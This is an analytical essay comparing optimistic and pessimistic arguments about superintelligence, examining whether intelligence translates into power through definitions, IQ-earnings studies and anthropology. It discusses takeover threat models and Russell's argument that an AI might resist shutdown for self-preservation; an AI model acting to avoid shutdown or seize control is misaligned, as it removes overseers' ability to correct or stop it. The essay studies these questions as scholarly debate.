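# Intelligence, values and power in arguments about superintelligent AI

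## Two arguments from human success to superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Such an intellect is hypothetical and usually assumed to be artificial. Some writers who take the prospect seriously expect it to end disease and poverty, and others expect it to cause human extinction. Both groups often start from the claim that intelligence made humans the dominant species and built civilisation. The optimists infer that more intelligence will bring more of civilisation's benefits, while the pessimists infer that humans will lose their dominance to anything more intelligent.

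In both arguments, intelligence means the ability to learn, reason, predict and plan across many kinds of problem, though some researchers define it as success at reaching goals. Power means the ability to bring about outcomes in the real world, including through other people. An agent's values, or final goals, are the things it pursues for their own sake. Its instrumental goals are the things it pursues because they help with something else. For example, a student who wants to become a doctor may want money only to pay for medical school.

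Alignment is how closely an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or users intend. Control is people's ability to direct, correct or stop the system. A system might be well aligned even if nobody could stop it, and a badly aligned system might do little harm as long as somebody can switch it off.

### The hopeful argument

The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell made the hopeful argument in a 2014 newspaper article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. "Everything that civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence," they wrote. They added that nobody can predict what people might achieve once AI tools magnify that intelligence, but that ending war, disease and poverty would be high on anyone's list.

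The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, made the argument at much greater length in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He gives two reasons to think that intelligence produces good outcomes. First, he writes that smarter people do better in almost every domain, from job performance and income to health and life satisfaction. Second, he argues that humans used intelligence to create science, medicine, energy, art and more, and so raised their standard of living roughly 10,000-fold over 4,000 years. He expects AI to augment human intelligence everywhere, giving every child a tutor, every scientist a collaborator and every leader an adviser. He suspects that the advisers may matter most, because a leader's better decisions affect everyone that person leads.

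Without the examples, the argument looks like this:

1. The achievements of civilisation are products of human intelligence.
2. AI will supply far more intelligence than people have on their own.
3. More intelligence will bring more achievements of the same kind.
4. Therefore life will get better for people.

The first three lines leave out what anyone uses the intelligence for. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who published an annotated copy of Andreessen's essay, objected that science, technology and mathematics also gave people instruments of destruction, and that any record looks splendid once the failures are deleted. His objection is a good one, because if intelligence produced both vaccines and nerve gas, we can expect more intelligence to have bigger effects, but we need a separate argument to show that those effects will be good.

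The argument therefore needs a premise about values, that AI will work towards human ends, and one about power, that the people in charge of it will use it reasonably well and let others share the gains. Andreessen addresses both elsewhere in the essay. He holds that AI has no ends of its own, since it is only code that people build, own and control. He also expects competition to spread the benefits, because the owner of a technology earns most by selling it to everybody. But he agrees that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. This concession means that human control of AI isn't enough to secure a good outcome, which also depends on who controls it and what they want.

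### The gorilla argument

The argument for fearing superintelligence rests on a comparison between species. In the abstract of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom attributes our species' dominant position to capabilities that the human brain has and other animals' brains lack. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Bostrom reasons that if machines surpassed human brains in general intelligence, they could become extremely powerful, and the fate of humankind would depend in the same way on what the machines did.

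Russell took up the comparison in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He called it the gorilla problem: whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains machines with substantially greater intelligence. A review from the Cato Institute quotes him on the apes' situation, which is that they have essentially no future beyond the one humans "deign to allow". The steps are these:

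1. What happens to gorillas depends mainly on humans.
2. Humans hold that position because they are more intelligent than gorillas.
3. People may build AI that is much more intelligent than humans.
4. Greater intelligence would put AI in the same position over humans.
5. Therefore what happens to humans would depend mainly on AI.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) gives a mechanism for the third line, quoting a 1965 passage by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep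 it under control. His reasoning about machine design does not guarantee that this condition will hold.

The conclusion of the gorilla argument is that humans would depend on AI, although readers often take it to be that humans would go extinct. Dependence can go well or badly. Humans have cleared gorillas' forests and also set up reserves to protect them, because particular humans wanted different things. An argument for disaster needs the further premise that the AI's values would be indifferent or hostile to human welfare.

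The fourth line also has a gap. It moves from what an AI system could work out to what it could bring about, which assumes that the system would find a way to turn intelligence into power over people who might be trying to stop it. Bostrom himself notes that humans have an advantage the apes lacked, because we get to make the first move. People will design the first of these machines and may be able to choose the conditions under which it starts. How much this helps depends on whether anyone knows how to use the advantage.

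Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that at present nobody does. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on this danger for longer than almost anyone, and Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is the strongest recent form of the fearful argument. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), its central claim is that if people build superhuman AI, the default outcome is that they lose control of it, with consequences severe enough to threaten humanity's survival. The book starts where Bostrom did, with intelligence, which is the power meant in the title of its opening chapter, "Humanity's Special Power" (*Resources for Chapter 1*, on the authors' website).

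In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares go further than Bostrom and Russell by taking a position on the two points that the comparison with gorillas leaves open. They hold that developers using anything like current techniques and understanding could not give a superintelligence goals that leave room for people, and that such a system would win a conflict with humanity. This is a very strong claim, although it allows that some future science of alignment could succeed. In a review for Lawfare, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) judged that the matter remains open.

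### The premise both arguments share

Both arguments depend on the premise that intelligence explains human success. Hawking and colleagues used it in both arguments within one short article. A few lines after crediting civilisation to intelligence, they imagined AI outsmarting financial markets, out-manipulating human leaders and developing weapons that people cannot understand. Hawking repeated the premise two years later at the launch of a research centre in Cambridge. According to the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* (2016), he expected powerful AI to be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to people, and said that nobody yet knew which. He was right not to use the premise to choose between these outcomes, because it is consistent with both.

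The premise also has a weak reading and a strong one, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing. The weak reading is that humans could not have built civilisation without their intelligence. Andreessen means this when he writes that without it we would all still be living in mud huts, and hardly anyone would dispute it. The strong reading is that more intelligence brings correspondingly more achievement or power, even beyond the human range. Both arguments require the strong reading, which doesn't follow from the weak one. Even if intelligence is necessary, other factors may limit what more of it can achieve.

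In Bostrom's own account of prehistory, several steps lie between intelligence and success. Fairly minor changes in brain size and organisation, he writes, led to a great leap in cognitive ability, which let humans think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and accumulate information over generations. Better technology followed, then agriculture and denser populations. More people had more ideas, the ideas spread faster, and some individuals could specialise. Intelligence starts the process in this account, but culture, population size and the division of labour account for much of the later success. Someone who thinks those later factors matter most could accept every step and still doubt that one very intelligent machine would repeat humanity's success.

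If the shared premise were false, both arguments would lose their support from history. Their conclusions could still be true, since an AI system might cure diseases or do terrible damage regardless of why humans came to dominate the planet.

The two arguments conflict over premises that each tends to leave out. The hopeful one assumes that people have the goals and the power and that AI is a means, while the fearful one assumes that the AI system has its own goals and ends up with the power. Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. He argues that evolution primed animals, but not software, to fight for survival, and that AI will no more come alive than a toaster will.

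Russell's reasoning about instrumental goals is a direct reply to this. A machine that has been switched off cannot complete its objective, so self-preservation is a useful subgoal for almost any objective, and a machine could adopt it without an evolved fear of death. The reply works only for systems that pursue objectives and plan ahead, and Andreessen would presumably deny that AI is like that. But he also promises AI tutors that are infinitely patient and compassionate, and Jacobs complained that the essay treats AI as a person in its hopeful passages and as mere code in its reassuring ones. Andreessen could fairly answer that a program can behave compassionately without feeling anything. But a program could also behave as if it wanted to stay switched on without wanting anything, and the behaviour is what would matter to the people trying to switch it off.

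The essay also contains a worry about power that fits poorly with its optimism. When Andreessen turns to alignment, he asks "Whose human values?" and warns that a small, isolated group is trying to decide the answer for everybody. He expects AI to become the control layer for everything in the world, so the rules for how it may operate could matter more than anything else ever has, and many people who fear AI would agree with him on this.

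### Where optimists and pessimists part

In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, who work at business schools, tried to measure what divides the two sides. They collected 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview series whose guests include many scientists and technologists, and used several language models to break what guests had said about AI into conclusions and supporting premises. Each premise was classified as a current fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or an evaluation of what is desirable.

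The corpus held 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity. The researchers paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. The researchers then looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers resolved all the others. If people disagreed equally often about every type of premise, the two columns below would match.

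| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal belief | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluation | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements are about causal beliefs and forecasts. In one pair, for example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks fears of catastrophe are overstated, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether capability will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AI systems could make other systems' failures recoverable.

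Koçak and colleagues grouped the arguments on each side and summed up the dispute as emergence against design. Pessimists most often described a loss of control, in which a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that have no place for humans (14 arguments from 12 speakers). Optimists most often argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence (10 arguments from 10 speakers). Some added that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it, which repeats Andreessen's point about evolution. None of these leading arguments depends on why humans came to dominate other species, perhaps because both sides take the answer for granted.

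The low figure for evaluations covers only disagreements about what the speakers themselves think desirable. Disputes about what an AI system would value fall under causal beliefs or forecasts, because they are about how such systems work. AI's values could therefore still be central to the argument. The sample is limited to one podcast's guests, and language models classified the disagreements. Human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but that check did not cover the later classification. An earlier project, in which opposing experts argued for months, also traced their differences to causal models and forecasts, and their views converged little.

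If the disagreement is mostly about causes and forecasts, evidence can bear on it. To judge the two arguments, one has to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

1. What are intelligence and power, and how closely do they go together?
2. Does intelligence explain why humans dominate other species?
3. How much more would greater intelligence achieve, and what would limit it?
4. Do more intelligent agents have better values?
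5. Would agents with many different final goals seek power as a means?
6. By what routes could a capable AI system come to hold power over people?
7. If people keep control of AI, which people benefit?

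## What intelligence and power mean, and how closely they go together

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) objects to a definition of intelligence that he had been using himself, the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. When he gave this definition to someone who had asked him what intelligence is, they replied that it would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel concedes the point and adds that, by the same definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

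Hardly anyone believes this about Stalin, so something must be wrong with the definition. It makes success a part of intelligence, and someone who has power can usually achieve their goals. If intelligence and power are roughly the same thing, "more intelligent agents have more power" is true by definition, like "bachelors are unmarried". Nobody would need to study gorillas or presidents to establish it, and we couldn't use it to predict what a new machine could do.

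An empty premise like this can make a weak argument look strong. One step of the gorilla argument is that people build AI that is more intelligent than humans, and the next is that its greater intelligence puts it in a dominant position. If intelligence means skill at learning and reasoning, a system's results in mathematics or programming are good evidence for the first step, but the second is a substantial claim about the world that could be false. If intelligence means success at reaching goals, the second step is trivial, but mathematics results do little to support the first, because a system might solve very hard problems and still be unable to get anyone to do anything. The argument seems easy only if we use the narrow meaning in the first step and the broad meaning in the second. The hopeful argument can go wrong in the same way, when "intelligence" covers both the insight behind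 a vaccine and the successful vaccination of a country.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Patel's answer was close to a definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Legg and Hutter. They collected definitions from psychologists, looked for what these had in common, and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They wanted a definition that would apply equally to people, dogs and computer programs, so they avoided listing particular mental abilities such as planning or abstract thought. They regard intelligence as the effect of such abilities, and they allow that another kind of mind might produce the same effect with abilities that humans lack.

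They then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. The reward is a number for how well things are going, and the agent's goal is to collect as much of it as possible.
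- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments where this total cannot exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the final score. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means that we add up the results over all the environments that a computer could in principle simulate.
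- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's score for universal intelligence.

An environment can be very simple. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent repeatedly guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If they are biased, another guess may be better, and an intelligent agent will notice the bias after a while and switch. Nobody could prepare an agent in advance for every environment in the sum, so a high score requires this kind of learning.

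To see how the formula ranks agents, suppose that only three environments exist, with complexities of 1, 2 and 2 bits.

| Environment | Weight | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Second | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Third | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Weighted total | | 0.70 | 0.55 |

Agent A is the more intelligent of the two because its weighted average across environments is higher, but an agent acts in only one environment. If that is the first environment, B can expect 0.9 and A only 0.6, so the less intelligent agent achieves more. B is a specialist, like IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

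This answers most of the Stalin example. Stalin did extremely well in one environment, the politics of the Soviet Communist Party, and his career is poor evidence of how he would have done in many others. The formula also gives every agent the same start, because all face the same environments with the same actions available. To compare Stalin with a clerk in a Soviet ministry by this standard, we would have to give the clerk Stalin's office, police and army and see how the clerk did. The formula leaves out such advantages, which are part of real power.

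Legg and Hutter give an example in which acting intelligently leads to failure. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" He hands over the note if the player answers yes and keeps it if the player answers no. By the thirteenth round, any sensible player is saying yes every time. But the player doesn't know that the man will shoot anyone who says yes in that round. Someone not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still call yes the intelligent answer, because it was the one most likely to succeed given what the player knew.

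Patel's objection therefore works much better against the sentence he used in conversation than against the formula. But the formula doesn't show that intelligence brings power either. An agent with a higher score does better on the weighted average by definition, but the score doesn't settle the factual question of whether that agent would do well in this particular world, starting from a data centre with people watching it.

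The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight by appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that appeal. The ranking of agents can also depend on the programming language, because the length of the shortest program varies with it. Another language might need two more bits to describe each of the last two environments in the table. Their weights would then fall to 1/16, and B would beat A by 0.475 to 0.40, although neither agent had changed. In practice, nobody can calculate an exact score for a real agent, since no general method exists for computing K.

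### Separating capability from power

A narrower definition makes the circularity easier to avoid. In *The Superintelligent Will*, a 2012 paper on what advanced AI systems might want, Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning (working out how to achieve a given goal). Someone can have a great deal of this skill and no power. For example, a prisoner may devise a perfect escape that depends on a key she cannot get. Under this definition, anyone who says that a superintelligence would become powerful is making a claim about the world and has to argue for it.

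The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They think that talk of intelligence conflates capability with power, and they prefer to use those two terms instead. A system's capability is what it can do when it has the access and resources a task needs. Its power is what it can bring about with the access and resources it actually has. For example, a model that can fill in a bank transfer without a mistake cannot move any money until someone connects it to an account. Connecting it increases its power but does not change its capability. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can limit the power of AI systems even as the systems become more capable.

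Psychologists make a similar allowance for human ability. *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015) describes an ability as the potential to do something given sufficient motivation and opportunity. A person may therefore lack power because they had no opportunity to gain it or because they never wanted it, and neither would count against their intelligence.

Intelligence and power are distinct concepts, but they are not independent, because some capabilities help a system gain access. A system that was very good at persuading people, or at finding flaws in software, might obtain account details that nobody had intended to give it. How far power follows capability is an empirical question, and people are the only agents for whom researchers have much data on it.

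### Intelligence, income and office

Intelligence tests are based on the finding that people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others. Researchers describe how closely test scores go with success using a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. At 0, success has no straight-line relation to the scores, and at 1, we could predict a person's success exactly from their score. A correlation of 0.3 is fairly typical of those discussed below. At that correlation, if we picked two people at random, the one with the higher score would also be the more successful about 60% of the time.

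Strenze pooled 49 data sets from long-running studies that tested people's intelligence when they were young and recorded how they were doing years later. All the data sets came from Western countries, 36 of them from the United States. He left out samples of college students and of people in a single company or occupation, because scores within those groups would be too similar. The table gives his results for education, occupation and income, along with related figures he took from other researchers' reviews.

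| Measure of success | Correlation with intelligence | Size of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Education | .56 | 84,828 people |
| Status of occupation | .43 | 72,290 people |
| Promotions at work | .28 | 21,290 people |
| Becoming the leader of a group | .25 | 65 studies |
| Income | .20 | 58,758 people |
| Popularity within a group | .10 | 38 studies |
| Success in negotiation | .07 | 862 people |

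Intelligence correlates most strongly with education, as one would expect, since education consists partly of taking tests. The correlations are weaker for becoming a leader and for earning money, and close to zero for negotiation, though the negotiation figure comes from only five studies. Much of people's power over one another comes from leading, being liked and negotiating, so these correlations give some support to Patel's suspicion that the intelligence tests measure is only loosely connected to power.

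The figure for income is probably too low, because some of the studies recorded what people earned in their early twenties, when future surgeons are still students. Strenze found almost no correlation between intelligence and income at that age, but a correlation of .31 by the late thirties. Jay Zagorsky tracked 7,403 Americans for 25 years and similarly found a correlation of .30 between their intelligence scores and later incomes, according to a Macmillan psychology textbook.

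It is less clear that intelligence causes the success. Parents' income predicts a person's own income as well as intelligence does, with a correlation of .20, and children from wealthier homes might do better both on tests and in life. But Strenze notes that intelligence still predicts success in studies that hold the parents' education, occupation and income constant, so family background cannot be the whole explanation. He also considers whether scores matter because colleges and employers use tests to select people, though he knew of only one published study that had tested this idea directly. To the extent that it is true, the correlation reflects how institutions treat people with high scores, and a machine with high scores might not receive the same treatment.

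Correlations across a whole population are also weak evidence about the people at the very top, where Patel found his examples. The best evidence about them comes from Sweden, whose armed forces tested nearly all young men for decades. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, matched the test results of 59,000 men with their later careers. Over most of the wage range, men who earned more had clearly higher scores, but above about €60,000 a year scores levelled off at one standard deviation above the average, higher than about 84% of people. Men in the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. Prestige followed a similar pattern. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive ability. The researchers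 suspect that luck and social background decide who gets to the top (University of Amsterdam, 2023).

The plateau may not be general, though. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with very similar data on Finnish conscripts and found no plateau. Instead, ability rose faster near the top of the earnings scale. Men in the top 1% of earners scored on average at the 80th percentile of the test, compared with the 68th percentile for men who earned more than about 90% of their peers. The paper is a preliminary draft, and Terviö could not explain why the two countries differ. Still, his wage data blur the differences among the highest earners, which should have made a steep rise harder to detect.

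I would not build anything on the plateau until somebody resolves this, 

but the two studies agree about the level. Top earners in both countries are clearly above average, and most of them are not among the cleverest people around. In Finland, 29% of the men in the top 1% of earners had reached the highest of the nine grades in the test, and the other 71% had not.

The pattern is similar among company bosses. In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2017) studied the military records of 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom later ran a company. The median chief executive of a large firm was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, and fewer than one in five were in the top 5%. The best predictor of becoming a chief executive was non-cognitive ability, which covers personal qualities that intelligence tests do not measure. Cognitive ability came second and height third,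 so Patel's remark that extreme power might go even less closely with intelligence than with height is wrong for Swedish executives, although he was thinking of people like Trump and Stalin.

On all three traits combined, the median boss of a large firm was in the top 5%. Yet more than a hundred times as many male managers in the corporate sector had better combinations of traits and did not become the boss of a large company during the seven years of the study. The traits accounted for only about a tenth of the extra pay that large-firm bosses receive, and for even less of the differences in company performance. Adams and colleagues conclude that such traits appear necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top.

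Political office is closer to what most people mean by power. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) examined more than 200,000 people who stood for national or municipal office in Sweden between 1982 and 2010, about 50,000 of whom won a seat. The politicians were more able than the general population and than their own siblings, so family background alone does not explain their positions. Average ability was lowest among unsuccessful candidates and rose through local councillors and mayors to members of parliament.

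Power does not seem to rise with ability at the last of those steps. Members of parliament are the more able group, but Dal Bó and colleagues report that Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, and municipalities spend about a quarter of the country's GDP. The parties also appear to promote their more able members, so intelligence leads to office partly because other people choose to reward it. That fits Patel's view that power comes mainly from authority and trust. A study of Swedish elections cannot show how intelligence helps someone who takes power by force.

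A rough calculation using the data on chief executives suggests that intelligence still matters once a person is reasonably bright. The median boss of a large Swedish firm is in the top 0.1% for income, which on a bell curve is about 3.1 standard deviations above the average. If intelligence and income have a correlation of 0.3, people with incomes that high should on average be 0.3 × 3.1, or about 0.93, standard deviations above the average in intelligence, which would put them in the top 18%. The median boss is actually in the top 17%.

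The most powerful people can be only moderately clever even if more intelligence helps at every level, because many other things help too, including luck, and a person needs a lot of them at once to reach the very top. LeCun often points out that some very clever people also have no wish to run anything. Patel writes that "the physicists are not running the world," which is what we should expect with a correlation of 0.3.

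### National averages

Intelligence might matter more to groups than to the individuals in them, as the economist Garett Jones argues in his 2015 book *Hive Mind*. Patel relies on this argument. In Patel's summary, a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, but a nation's average IQ is strongly related to how well it does, because smarter societies save more, cooperate more and can organise people to build things like semiconductors. For example, Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, and Patel thinks this helped it acquire an empire.

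If Jones is right, the weak correlations among individuals could be a poor guide to what AI systems would achieve together. A reader who replied to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined thousands of nearly identical copies of one very capable model, all pursuing the same goals. Such copies would be a group from the start and would not have to win one another's trust the way people do.

The evidence for Jones's claim is much weaker than the evidence about individuals. A strong correlation between national averages does not by itself show that people benefit from having clever neighbours. Luck and family connections make a large difference to one person's income but mostly cancel out in the average of millions, so we would expect IQ and income to correlate more strongly across countries than across individuals even if neighbours had no effect. Jones also claims, as his argument requires,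 that an extra IQ point goes with a bigger rise in income between countries than within them. Testing this means comparing the average IQs of countries, and the data on those are bad.

Most such comparisons are based on figures assembled by the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen. For many countries they had no test results and used the scores of neighbouring countries instead, and many of their samples were small or unrepresentative. In 2010, the psychologist Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the studies from sub-Saharan Africa and found that Lynn had left out many samples with higher scores. Even good samples would be hard to compare. Legg and Hutter observe that cultures value different mental abilities, which makes an objective comparison between them difficult and perhaps impossible. Rich countries can also afford better schools, food and medicine,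 all of which raise test scores, so part of the correlation must come from wealth increasing intelligence. Jones's mechanism is plausible, but nobody can tell from these figures how large its effect is.

### Whether the human range is too narrow

People who fear superintelligence reply to this evidence by saying that humans are nearly identical in intelligence when compared with chimpanzees or with the machines that may be coming. So, they argue, it doesn't matter that clever people are only slightly more powerful than average people.

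Statisticians call the problem range restriction. Nearly everyone in a professional basketball league is very tall, so height may have little to do with who earns the most, even though it had a lot to do with who got in. Strenze left out the college students for the same reason. If humans span only a narrow range of intelligence, as the players do of height, a weak correlation among humans is compatible with a strong one across minds in general.

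The statistics behind this reply are sound. With a correlation of 0.3, each additional standard deviation of intelligence goes with an average of 0.3 standard deviations more power, and other influences on power produce the scatter around that line. If the standard deviation of intelligence in some population of minds were five times the human one, and the slope and scatter stayed the same, the correlation would be 1.5 / √(1.5² + 0.91) = 0.84, where 1.5 is five times 0.3 and 0.91 is the variance of the scatter (1 − 0.3²). With ten times the human variation, it would be 0.95. Patel's examples do not rule out the possibility that intelligence would account for almost all the differences in power in such a population, even if each extra unit of it helped no more than it helps us.

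But the calculation holds only if the slope stays the same, and we don't know whether it does. If we extend the straight line to a system whose intelligence is 20 standard deviations above the human average, the system should be 6 standard deviations above the average in power. On a bell curve, about one person in a billion is that far up, so the system would rank with the eight or so most powerful people alive. Believing this figure requires several assumptions that the human studies don't support.

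A score 20 standard deviations above the average has no clear meaning. An IQ score measures how someone did relative to a group of people, which is why Legg and Hutter reject it as a measure for machines. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in 10^88 would score that high, so no human group could give the number a meaning. We would also have to treat the whole correlation as the effect of intelligence, when some of it reflects family background and the use of tests to hand out places. And the people in these studies had bodies, legal rights, bank accounts and many years to win other people's trust. An AI system might have none of these, or it might have advantages that no person has had, such as the ability to copy itself.

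Even if we grant all of that, the argument still needs power to rise in a straight line with intelligence, and a bend too slight to notice among humans would change the answer completely. For example, if x is intelligence, power could be 0.3x, which is a straight line, 0.3x + 0.00075x³, which bends slightly upward, or 0.3x − 0.00075x³, which bends slightly downward.

| Intelligence, in standard deviations above average | Power on the straight line | Power with the upward bend | Power with the downward bend |
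|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 6 | 12 | 0 |

At 3 standard deviations, a level that about one person in 740 reaches, the three predictions differ by a few hundredths. No existing study could tell them apart, because the Swedish and Finnish data do not even agree on whether ability levels off among top earners. At 20 standard deviations, depending on the prediction, the system is either far more powerful than any human who has ever lived or exactly as powerful as the average person.

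Someone who argues that superintelligence must dominate because intelligence already helps people a little is assuming one of the first two curves. A sceptic who points to unremarkable chief executives and expects superintelligence to be just as unremarkable is assuming the third. The human data fit all three equally well. To choose between them, we need evidence from much larger gaps in intelligence, such as the gap between humans and other apes, or an account of what a more intelligent agent could do that people cannot.

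## Whether intelligence explains human dominance over other species

Humans and chimpanzees differ far more in intelligence and power than any two people do. About eight billion people live all over the world, while at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees survive in Africa. According to the gorilla argument, human intelligence explains such differences, and human brains are indeed roughly three times as large as those of other great apes. But humans also learn from one another far more than other apes do, which might be the main reason for their success.

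### Brainpower and culture

In *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on the website of his institute, MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that intelligence explains human dominance. He writes that this "one trick cured smallpox and built airplanes and cultivated wheat and tamed fire". Early humans had no claws, armour or venom, and nobody watching them could have guessed that their descendants would set off nuclear explosions or edit DNA. When people object that success also takes charisma, guns or money, Yudkowsky replies that charisma comes from the brain too, and that humans had to invent guns and money before they could use them.

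He admits that science may not yet know how intelligence gave humans their dominance. In *The cognitive niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) proposes a mechanism. Apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism that would be better off keeping it. Prey and plants therefore evolve defences such as speed, armour and poison, and over many generations the animals that eat them evolve ways around those defences. Humans can think of a new trap, or a way to remove a poison, within a single lifetime, and the other species can respond only by evolving. Pinker notes that prehistoric humans seem to have driven many large animals to extinction whenever they first reached a new place.

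He takes an example from the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon, who watched Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon fill an armadillo's burrow with smoke. After they had dug several holes without finding the animal, one man tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it. The others put their ears to the ground, heard where the knot was, and dug up the armadillo on the first try. The hunters had learned some of this technique from earlier generations and improvised the rest.

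Pinker argues that know-how, language and cooperation evolved together because each makes the others more valuable, so he doesn't attribute human dominance to intelligence alone. For example, a hunter can teach somebody to fish without losing the skill, whereas he loses any fish he gives away. Pinker sees no need, however, to give cultural evolution a primary role, beyond what people ordinarily call history.

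Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, dispute the view that intelligence explains human dominance. They accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds. But they argue that no individual is smart enough to work out how to survive in even one of the places where people live. In their account, humans survive through cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that grow over generations because people learn from one another. Henrich made the same case for general readers in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015).

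Cumulative culture can work without much insight. Suppose your uncle's bow shoots further than yours. It is thicker, tapers less and has a different plait in the sinew, but only the plait makes a difference. If you copy all three features, you get the better bow without needing to know why it is better. Somebody else can then combine your plait with another bowyer's design. After enough generations, the community may have a bow that none of its members could have invented.

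Inventions tend to mix luck with reasoning. In 1824 Jens Reimer, a hunter in West Greenland, wanted to stop his kayak veering off course while he aimed a gun. He first tried trailing a line behind it, which failed. He then tried a half-submerged wooden plate modelled on the rudders of European ships, but it was noisy and kept coming loose. Younger hunters made poor copies of the plate and, out of embarrassment, hid them below the waterline, where they turned out to work. Boyd and colleagues use this story to show how innovations arise by accident and small improvements. It also shows that Reimer had to understand the problem and experiment before there was anything to copy.

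The two explanations lead to different predictions about whether people understand their own techniques. If individuals reasoned their way to a technique, at least some of them should know why it works. In Fiji, women avoid certain marine species while pregnant or breastfeeding, which protects them from toxins. The women share these taboos but give quite different explanations for them. We would expect this if the taboos spread because people copied respected women, whether or not anyone ever understood the danger.

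### The timing argument

In *Better without AI*, the former AI researcher David Chapman disputes the gorilla argument by pointing to when humans became powerful. He writes that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees, and that technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. He adds that the later jump in power that came with industry almost certainly had nothing to do with a rise in innate intelligence. The philosopher Magnus Vinding makes a similar point in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020). He argues that the great leap in human understanding unfolded gradually and sped up in recent centuries, rather than coming soon after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. He regards it as a product of culture as much as of biology.

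The dates below for the spread of humans across the world come from Boyd and colleagues, and the date for modern anatomy from Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*.

| Approximate time | Event |
|---|---|
| 200,000 years ago | People look like us |
| 70,000 years ago | People in Africa behave in recognisably modern ways |
| 60,000 to 50,000 years ago | People spread out of Africa |
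| 45,000 years ago | People reach Australia |
| 30,000 years ago | People reach the Arctic Ocean |
| 13,000 years ago | People live almost as far south as the tip of South America |
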